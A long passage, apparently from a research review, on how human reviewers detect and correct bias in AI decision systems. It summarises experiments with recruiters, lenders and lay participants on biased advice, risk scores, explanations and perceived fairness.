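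The best threshold for objecting depends on how rare unfair outputs are and how bad each kind of mistake is. According to a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from an unfair output as from a fair one (95% divided by 5%). Objecting as readily as the reviewer in the table makes sense only if missing an unfair output is about 15 times as bad as objecting needlessly. An organisation that wants many objections should therefore expect most to be mistaken and allow time to deal with them.

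Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer does this. The reviewer in the table judges 79.5% of outputs correctly, while someone who approves everything without looking judges 95% correctly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI advice. That research mostly measures accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and neither measure shows whether the way a system presents its advice has changed how much evidence people want before acting.

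The invented hit and false alarm rates are close to what Jakob and colleagues found. In their first experiment, the volunteers' average sensitivity (1.66) and average threshold imply that they caught about 75% of unjust decisions and objected to about 16% of just ones. A quarter of the decisions were unjust, so about 60% of objections would have been right. If only 5% had been unjust, about 20% of objections would have been right.

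The volunteers were also more likely to suspect bias when the panel refused a rise than when it granted one, whether or not the decision was just. If reviewers of AI advice behave similarly, they will be less likely to suspect bias that takes the form of undeserved favours, such as COMPAS's low scores for White defendants who were later arrested again.

### When there is no agreed correct answer

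Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which outputs were unfair. Jakob and colleagues knew because they had written the rule for who deserved a pay rise. Many predictions can eventually be checked for accuracy, for example by seeing whether a defendant came to court. But judging whether an output was unfair requires choosing a standard, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge.

Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment. The developer of a hiring model promises that the selection rate for every group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the model selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised 80%. A reviewer might still consider the result fair, with some reason, because seven interviews can't be divided equally between ten women and ten men. EU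 non-discrimination law doesn't set a percentage that would settle the matter, and courts have relied less on statistics than on context and their own judgement.

Two equally observant reviewers can therefore disagree about the same file. If a court used the separate risk thresholds that would have equalised false positive rates in Broward County, a reviewer who wants equal error rates would approve its decisions, but one who wants the same threshold for everyone would object to some of them. Unless the court has said which standard to apply, nobody can say which reviewer is mistaken.

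The difficulty is greater in legal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier note that no one can establish the correct outcome of a case independently of legal procedure, so the only check on a court's decision is another court's decision. An appeal can replace a judgment, but it can't independently establish which decision was correct.

### Time, workload and blame

Reviewers usually have to make these judgements in a hurry. If every objection in the example took half an hour to investigate, the reviewer would spend about 112 hours to find 35 unfair outputs, or more than three hours for each. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that people are bad at staying alert during long passive monitoring. A reviewer with less time misses more unfair outputs, because looking at less of the file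 lowers sensitivity. A reviewer who loses credit for every delay also has a reason to raise the threshold for objecting, which lets more unfair outputs through.

Selective labels also make it easier to blame a judge for releasing a defendant than for detaining one. If a judge overrides a high-risk flag and the defendant commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have been harmless if released. A judge who cared only about avoiding criticism would follow every high-risk flag, including those wrongly given to members of one subgroup.

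It is equally hard to show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Laux and Ruschemeier write that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias. They suggest that experts could check records of the reviewer's work, such as time stamps, for signs of inattention. A reviewer who approves a 40-page file in 15 seconds probably hasn't read it, though the time stamp doesn't show whether the decision was wrong.

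### What a single file can reveal

There is still a good case for individual review, because reviewers often have information that the model lacks, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo (both examples are from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). They can use it to correct a mistake without knowing the model's error rates. If a benefits model treats missed appointments as a sign of fraud, a caseworker who learns that a claimant was in hospital can reject the flag. Disabled claimants probably miss more appointments for that reason, so a caseworker who always asks could reduce a bias against them without noticing it. But face-to-face contact also brings distractions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention demeanour and the judge's own fatigue as influences that are poor guides to risk.

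Some bias is also visible in a single case. A caseworker can question a fraud score sheet that adds points for being born abroad, or a risk score that counts a conviction dated before the defendant's birth. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, which is about police transcription software, quotes the view that human intuition may detect only "obvious failures or outliers". Openly weighting a characteristic is also an imperfect sign of unfairness, since Wisconsin's separate scoring for women made their scores more accurate.

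An experiment with doctors suggests that reviewers can correct an AI system's individual errors without noticing a pattern in them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, classify 40 recordings of heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers made the system steadily worse, from 90% correct in the first ten cases to 0% in the last ten. In those last ten, the physicians gave the right answer 58% of the time, which meant rejecting the system's advice. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A model that failed for just one subgroup would be harder to catch, because it would keep giving good advice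 about everyone else.

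## Experiments with recruiters, lenders and lay reviewers given biased advice

A reviewer who can't tell that a model is biased may still avoid its influence by giving its advice little weight. Researchers can measure that weight in experiments by showing people the same kinds of applicants with different advice and comparing their choices.

### Recruiters and lenders in Germany and Italy

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The same team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, explains how they built the AI.

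The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a lending game in which they borrowed 100 units (worth €4.30), turned them into 300 and decided how much to repay. On average, applicants got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried software designed to reduce bias, but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once. Using gender and nationality made the generic models more accurate, but also discriminatory, because they lowered an applicant's grade for being a woman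 or an Italian.

That summer, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters needed someone good at sums, and lenders needed someone who would repay. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. The AI graded each fact about an applicant from double minus to double plus and gave the applicant an overall grade.

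The researchers told one group that its AI took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that relying on its AI would ensure that they did not discriminate.

The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one.

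Following the advice would have earned them more, as the next table shows.

| | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, no AI | 59.1 sums | |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Recruiters, discriminatory AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Lenders, no AI | 109.1 units repaid | |
| Lenders, fair AI | 107.2 units repaid | 114.9 units repaid |
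| Lenders, discriminatory AI | 109.8 units repaid | 119.8 units repaid |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, though, because the models scored the same 528 people whose results they were trained on. The professionals also could not find out that the advice was good. In follow-up discussions, some complained that they had received no feedback on their own performance or the AI's.

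This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly preferred women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, even though 51% had said beforehand that they favoured men. The preference disappeared among people who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the discriminatory one. Since the original preference was only about four percentage points, a weak influence could reverse it. The reversal came mainly from male participants.

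The discriminatory AI also shifted participants' choices against Italian applicants. The effect was larger for Italian participants, who had shown no such bias when they decided alone. The fair AI did not change German participants' bias against Italian applicants. Its grades did not depend on nationality, but participants could still see each applicant's nationality and use it in their decisions.

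The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. The conference paper concludes that people followed the discriminatory AI more often when it agreed with their preferences. Men were indeed more affected than women by an AI that favoured men, but Italians were more affected than Germans by one that favoured Germans. People who had said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but this link was about equally strong with and without AI.

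The professionals who used the discriminatory AI had read what it did, but on a four-point scale they rated it as fair as the others rated the fair AI. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the rest to have followed its advice. An employer who surveyed these reviewers would therefore have learned little about the model's bias or its effect on their decisions.

### The employer's interests

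Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for hour-long interviews in which they worked through similar choices aloud. The interviewers then revealed how the AI had reached its recommendations. Several interviewees judged the advice by whether it served their employer. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected company strategy.

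Most of the thirteen volunteers did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They saw themselves as representing the employer's view and showed little wish to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the project, says that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the answers suggest one reason a reviewer might notice bias and still let it through.

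The interviewees also thought they were better than the AI at seeing how facts about a person fit together. One weighed an applicant's age against his nationality and education to guess how secure his income was. They assumed that the AI simply added up a separate grade for each fact, but the models could combine facts in complicated ways. Gaudeul and colleagues admit that their display gave the wrong impression by showing the grades separately. Some of the distrust may therefore have come from the explanation meant to help people understand the AI.

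### Résumé screening in the United States

In an American experiment, participants agreed with biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people online and obtained usable data from 528, covering 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

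Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and the student or cultural groups they belonged to indicated their race or ethnicity. All were men. ChatGPT wrote their work histories, and the researchers used the four that a separate group of volunteers had rated most similar in quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers discarded the 15% of original trials in which participants chose him.

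Every participant first did one scenario without advice, then three more in random order with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Neutral recommendations included one White candidate and one who was not White. Severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate level, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and measured how often the models favoured White candidates. Some participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction.

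Because participants had to pick three people, a valid choice always included two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they picked two White candidates.

| Advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 90% | 85% |
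| Severely against White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices were close to even both without advice and with neutral advice, and the differences between the two conditions were not statistically significant. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and still followed it between 85% and 91% of the time. The evidence on moderate bias is weaker for low-paid jobs, where some comparisons with neutral or no advice were not statistically significant.

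These percentages measure how often one group got most of the interviews, so they overstate how completely the other candidates lost out. When participants gave White candidates the majority 90% of the time, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. That is still a large gap between equally qualified people. The other candidates' rate was 58% of the White candidates' rate, well below the 80% the developer promised in the earlier recruitment example.

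### Opinions of the advice, and the implicit association test

After the task, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good and how important the advice had been. Participants who called it poor were still influenced by it. For high-paid jobs, advice severely biased against White candidates made these participants 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were with no advice.

Among people who called the advice unimportant, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4% on average when it followed a common stereotype, recommending White men for high-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones, but by 49.3% when the bias was reversed. They may have recognised and resisted the familiar form of discrimination but not recognised the reverse. However, the analysis was exploratory, and each participant gave a single opinion about advice that had ranged from neutral to severely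 biased.

The researchers also tested whether taking an implicit association test could reduce bias. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in speed are meant to reveal associations they may not be aware of, in this case between race and social status. Some participants took the test before screening résumés and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first tended to make less stereotypical choices. For example, their preference for Black candidates for high-paid jobs was about 13% higher.

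The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, overstated the result when it announced that "bias dropped 13%". The order of the tasks affected how participants treated high-paid and low-paid jobs overall, but none of the specific comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant. The researchers also did not report a significant change in how closely participants followed the AI. The test may have reduced stereotyping in general without helping participants resist biased advice, and their scores on it did not help predict their choices.

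### Why one study found aversion and the other imitation

The two experiments differed in many ways besides their results.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,411 HR and banking professionals | 528 people from an online panel |
| Pay | More if the chosen applicant did well | Fixed fee of $8.65 |
| Told about the AI's bias | Yes | No |
| Time limit | None mentioned | Four minutes for each set of five résumés |
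| Candidates | Real people with different abilities | Invented, four of them equally qualified |
| Form of the advice | Grades for each fact and overall | Recommended or not |
| Agreement with the strongest advice | About 55% | 85% to 91% |

Because so much changed at once, we can't be certain which difference mattered most. But the warning about bias probably doesn't explain the professionals' reluctance. If it did, people with the fair AI should have followed it more, and they did not. Noticing bias can still matter in other settings. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI once they noticed it was biased.

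Pay doesn't explain the difference in any simple way either. The professionals earned more for choosing good applicants, which gave them a reason to follow good advice, while the online participants earned the same whatever they chose. Performance pay might have made the professionals think harder about each pair, but it didn't help them recognise that the AI's judgements were better than their own.

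Equal qualifications are a more likely cause. When four résumés are about equally good, a recommendation conveniently breaks the tie, and following it appears to do no harm. The professionals in the JRC study could see differences between applicants and already had views about them. Before the task, the team had asked them which characteristics they valued and shown them a table of their answers, which probably encouraged them to use their own criteria.

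Wilson and colleagues' time limit probably added to the effect, since people in a hurry may rely on whatever shortcut is available. Participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé because recruiters often work that fast. The JRC's participants had only six facts to compare for each of two people. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people who had hired before were harder to influence, but few online panel members are full-time recruiters.

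Algorithm aversion was not much protection against bias. The professionals mostly disregarded the AI, and the discriminatory version still turned their choices against women.

### Simulated advice and invented applicants

Wilson's participants screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI, whose recommendations the researchers had decided in advance. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington that real hiring data are almost impossible to get because they are so sensitive. Unlike real data, the simulation let the researchers attribute differences in choices to the advice, since they assigned it randomly and the candidates were equally good. They could also test biases that existing systems may not have, such as a severe preference for Black men in high-paid jobs.

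Discrimination is easy to measure when applicants are equally qualified, but recruiters then lack the best reason to override the AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate because the AI preferred someone else. It included an unqualified fifth candidate, but the AI never recommended him, so it didn't test this either.

The JRC's applicants were real people, so the researchers could work out what was lost when participants ignored the AI. But the job was only five minutes of arithmetic. In workshops afterwards, recruiters questioned why an applicant's income should matter for hiring. Several professionals said the interview was the most important part of a real decision, but the study had reduced it to a single questionnaire score.

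Neither experiment can show how often employers make biased decisions with AI. That depends on the models they buy, the pressure their staff work under, and whether anyone checks the results. Records of real hiring, such as those from a Danish recruiting platform, are better evidence of this, although researchers using them have less control over what the reviewer sees.

### Crime predictions from a race-blind score

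The hiring experiments mostly tested whether people would pass on bias already in the advice. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, instead tested whether people would introduce bias when they used a score that had passed a common fairness check, calibration. The score came from a risk model they built from US court records without using race or gender.

The participants were 554 people from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each read descriptions of 25 real defendants, including their race and gender, and estimated the chance that each would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. About half of the participants also saw the model's score. All of them could earn a bonus for accuracy, using this formula:

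reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicts a 50% chance earns 0.75 either way, while someone who predicts 10% earns 0.99 if the defendant keeps to the terms and 0.19 otherwise.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
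| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better when they saw the score, but they would have done better still by copying it. The improvement was similar for Black and White defendants, but people who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for White defendants.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared the average prediction from those who saw it (t) with the average from those who didn't (c) and with the score itself (r):

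influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

If people without the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 37% on average, the score has moved estimates 70% of the way towards it, so its influence is 0.7. When the score was lower than the estimates people made without it, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. This greater readiness to accept higher risk scores for Black defendants fits the definition of selective adherence.

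The relative difference is about 26%, but the difference is small in practice. A higher score raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants. This difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen compared averages for each defendant, but it was when they analysed every prediction separately.

Participants predicted a higher risk than the model for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of White defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures from the model once the researchers accounted for other facts, such as previous arrests and convictions. Black defendants had more arrests and convictions on average, and the model had already allowed for them. Participants counted a long record twice when they added risk for it, which a reviewer could do without thinking about race.

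Participants were again poor judges of the model. Green and Chen calculated the gap in false positive rates for the 25 defendants each person saw, and found no significant relationship between that gap and how fair the person thought the model was. This is unsurprising with only 25 cases. People who felt more confident in their predictions were slightly less accurate. Participants could, however, tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, unlike the JRC's professionals.

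*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk abstract published by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes work with Green on pretrial release and lending. It reports that people shown risk scores also became more averse to risk. They may therefore have changed how much weight they gave to the danger of releasing someone, as well as their estimate of that danger. Judges who reacted this way might detain more people without thinking any of them more dangerous than before.

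*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, another 2019 experiment with lay people, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, found that machine advice had only a small effect on bail decisions. It mostly moved people towards predicting that a defendant would not reoffend. Telling participants after each case what had happened did not make them follow the advice more. The effect may have been smaller than in Green and Chen's experiment because these participants predicted whether someone would reoffend, while Green and Chen asked for a percentage. Advice that raises an estimate from 30% to 37% changes a percentage answer but doesn't turn a "no" into a "yes".

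### Advice that fits a stereotype

Green and Chen found selective adherence through a general comparison of predictions. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Their Dutch participants considered predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about those teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

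In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm's advice no more than the human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both algorithmic and human advice, which suggests that the stereotype mattered more than any special trust in machines.

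The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They ran that study shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but untested, because there was no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. The civil servants may also have differed from the general public for other reasons, such as their training. Whatever the explanation, not every group of reviewers will show selective adherence in every setting.

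### After the AI is withdrawn

All of these experiments measured decisions made while the advice was available. *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, also measured decisions made afterwards. In three experiments, volunteers classified images in a simulated medical task. Some had help from an AI that made a systematic error, and they tended to repeat it. They went on making the same kind of mistake after the AI's help ended.

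The bias concerned a type of image, not a subgroup of people, and the volunteers were not clinicians making real diagnoses. A recruiter with firm views about applicants might learn less from an AI than a volunteer facing an unfamiliar task. Even so, an organisation that finds a bias and switches off the model may need to keep checking its staff's decisions, because some staff could have learned the bias from the model.

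## How people perceive biased AI, and what that does to their review

To correct a biased recommendation deliberately, a reviewer has to notice that the system treats groups differently, judge the difference unfair, and override the recommendation for that reason.

Each step can fail on its own. Suppose a bank's model gives women lower credit scores than men with the same finances. One loan officer never notices. Another notices but assumes women really are worse at repaying and leaves the scores alone. A third thinks the scores are unfair but follows them because the bank expects it. A fourth overrides the scores of several women but happens to pick the ones who will default.

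Many studies ask people how fair a system is, which doesn't separate noticing a gap between groups from judging whether that gap is fair. The answers measure perceived fairness, which is how fair people judge a system or decision to be, rather than any measured difference between groups. A high rating could come from someone who never noticed a gap or from someone who noticed it and approved. Utz (2024), citing a review by Starke and colleagues, adds that these studies mostly ask about fairness in general, or about procedure and treatment, rather than about discrimination against groups.

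### Noticing a difference

Even in a table of error rates, where a gap between groups should be easiest to notice, the layout affects what people pick out. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, asked 16 people who build machine-learning models to audit two models that rated employees' performance. Software calculated ten measures, such as accuracy and false positive rates, for each combination of sex and ethnicity, then flagged the 12 measures on which a group differed significantly from everyone outside it.

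Each auditor used two versions of the software. One showed every measure and highlighted the 12. The other listed only the 12, but the auditor could click a group's name to see the rest. The table shows how many measures the average auditor marked for further investigation.

| | All measures shown, 12 highlighted | List of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures chosen | 7.31 | 8.19 |
| Other measures chosen | 2.25 | 0.56 |
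| Minutes spent | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. That difference matters because the software can miss large gaps in small groups. In one example, the model gave the top rating to none of the Hispanic men who deserved it, compared with 85% of other men. Even that gap had a p-value of 0.035, not far below the usual cutoff of 0.05, presumably because the data included very few such men. Some auditors chose unflagged measures for sensible reasons, such as an extreme value or a group with few members in the training data. When auditors had the list, they mostly stopped looking for such measures.

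These were specialists looking at group statistics. A caseworker usually has one person's file, sometimes with an explanation showing which facts counted most in the AI's prediction. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help people notice bias. Participants read profiles of loan applicants and predicted who would repay on time, with advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some profiles gave the applicant's gender. Others gave the applicant's university instead, which the AI could use as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

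Explanations that mentioned gender helped participants notice the unfairness, but those that mentioned the applicant's university did not. Without an explanation, participants had little evidence of bias. Each participant saw ten applicants in the first round, and the AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, a difference too small to reliably indicate bias. Participants who saw the university profiles recognised the unfairness more often once the researchers told them that the AI was biased and which universities had mostly female students.

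People's existing beliefs also affect whether they trust a biased system. In *Is This System Biased?*, Jussupow, Meza Martínez and colleagues (2021) gave 339 people one of three loan-forecasting systems: a gender-biased one with explanations, a neutral one with explanations, or one without explanations. Only people with at least a moderate awareness of gender stereotypes in society considered the biased system untrustworthy. The others trusted it because its explanations made it more transparent than the system without them. The study measured trust, so these participants may have missed the role of gender in the explanations, or seen it and thought it reasonable.

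### Judging the difference

Someone who notices a gap in error rates still has to decide whether it is justified. The gap may simply reflect different base rates, a problem known as infra-marginality. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people take such differences into account.

In one study, 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning, imagined a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in two groups of patients, Race A and Race B. In one example, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems.

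| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap kept | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. Its lead was statistically significant over the averaging system but less certain over the first system.

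That preference is odd, because the first system would help patients of Race B without harming patients of Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models' accuracy as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that any system could reach 88% accuracy for a group when a model built for that group reached only 78%.

Participants considered what caused the accuracy gap. When the race with the more accurate model also had three or twenty times as much training data, the ratings of the three systems no longer differed significantly. When the race with less data had the more accurate model, participants mostly gave clearly higher ratings to the system that kept the gap. This makes sense because a developer can fix a gap caused by missing data by collecting more, but a gap in the other direction probably has another cause.

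The study is only indirect evidence about infra-marginality because the researchers varied accuracy instead of base rates, which they thought would confuse people. A cancer test that works less well for one race is more obviously defective than a risk score that wrongly flags more people in a group with more reoffenders. The participants were also a select group, recruited partly through a university computer science department. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded many others for inconsistent or hasty answers.

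People also judge a system by the facts it uses. The revised version of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) reports a December 2021 survey in which 329 Americans rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it would be to use each of eight inputs from the COMPAS data in a bail decision. They considered the current charge and adult criminal record largely fair, the juvenile record less so, and age, gender and race unfair.

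Respondents of different political views ranked the inputs in much the same order but disagreed about how fair they were overall. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, or nearly one point from end to end. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower than other respondents did. Only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and the survey can't show that doing so changed their minds.

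An input that seems unfair can make a system more accurate, as sex did in Wisconsin's risk scores. A reviewer who judges a system by its inputs would still object to those scores.

Attempts to correct unfairness divide people further. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that liberals and members of racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms, which favour marginalised groups, as positively as fair ones. Conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated affirmative algorithms as negatively as discriminatory ones. They disagreed partly about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

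### When an algorithm discriminates

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people are less likely to see bias in the same disparity when it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, because they believe algorithms treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups shared this belief. The belief made people more willing to endorse the stereotypes behind a disparity and less willing to act against the disparity. People seem to reason that if an impartial machine rates women lower, women must be worse at the job.

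People can recognise discrimination and still not be very angry about it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about cases of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

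Some of this is reasonable, since an algorithm has no malice to be angry about. The finding on liability is more troubling, because the company chose the algorithm and the rejected applicants lose just as much. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) warns that algorithms can both systematise discrimination and obscure it. If reviewers share these attitudes, they will start out less suspicious of a model than of a colleague with the same record. But these results measure anger at a news story and willingness to act, not overrides, so they don't show how much harm the attitudes do in a real review.

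### From suspicion to override

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examines how explanations affect both people's opinions and their decisions. In the study, 600 people from an online panel read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search for candidates online make similar judgements. Participants saw an AI's recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

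| Person described | AI's recommendation | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher (right) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Professor (right) | 1 |
| Man, professor | Professor (right) | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Teacher (right) | 1 |

All six mistakes fitted the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The researchers chose them because real models tend to make this kind of mistake.

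One third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendations. The others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most. The researchers had trained two models, one that used words about the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and one that used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". Both models gave the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so they were equally biased by any measure based on their errors.

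After the task, the participants who had seen highlighted words rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that they upheld ethical standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 for the model that highlighted job words and 2.54 for the model that highlighted gendered words, although both made the same recommendations.

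Participants who thought the AI was less fair also overrode it more. The average override rate fell from 52% of recommendations among those with the lowest fairness ratings to 31% among those with the highest, or about five percentage points for each point on the scale. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports a 4.5-percentage-point difference in overrides between gendered and job words. A one-point difference in perceived fairness is therefore about large enough to explain that difference.

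But highlighting did not make people better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. They had some ability to do this, since every group overrode wrong recommendations more often than right ones. As perceived fairness fell, people corrected more of the AI's mistakes and also rejected more of its correct recommendations, and both increased at about the same rate. Average accuracy was 59% without highlighting, 57% with job words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences were not statistically significant.

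The highlighted words showed participants that the AI was using gender, but not which recommendations were wrong. A woman whose biography says "she" and "husband" may well be a teacher. Participants who saw such words became more likely to change "teacher" to "professor" for women, whatever their real jobs.

Highlighting still changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without it, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words narrowed the gap to 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. When the AI highlighted job words, participants rated it as fairer, and the gap widened as a result.

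The narrower gap is an improvement if judged by comparing error rates, and women professors benefited. But the decisions were no more accurate, and the change harmed some men by introducing errors that the AI had not made.

The experiment also made poorly targeted overrides look less harmful than they would often be, because half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, apart from those for the two biographies that went against the stereotype. The next table uses invented figures to show the effect of such overrides when the model is more accurate. In each row, a reviewer sees 100 recommendations, suspects bias and overrides 40 of them at random.

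| Wrong recommendations among the 100 | Mistakes corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| 5 | 2 | 38 | −36 |

Real reviewers would do somewhat better than chance. But if suspicion makes them override more decisions without helping them find the wrong ones, it does more harm the more accurate the model is.

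A developer could also exploit these results to mislead reviewers. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can hide a model's use of sensitive information, for example by pointing to innocent-looking facts that correlate with it. A developer who did this could make a biased model seem fairer and reduce the number of overrides.

The researchers assigned the highlighted words at random, so the words caused the differences in ratings and in overrides. They did not assign people's opinions, so low perceived fairness may have led people to override, or people who had already overridden a lot may have called the AI unfair to make sense of what they had done. The participants were also lay people doing an unfamiliar task for small bonuses, and a recruiter might be better at picking out the wrong recommendations.

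### Recognising bias and following it anyway

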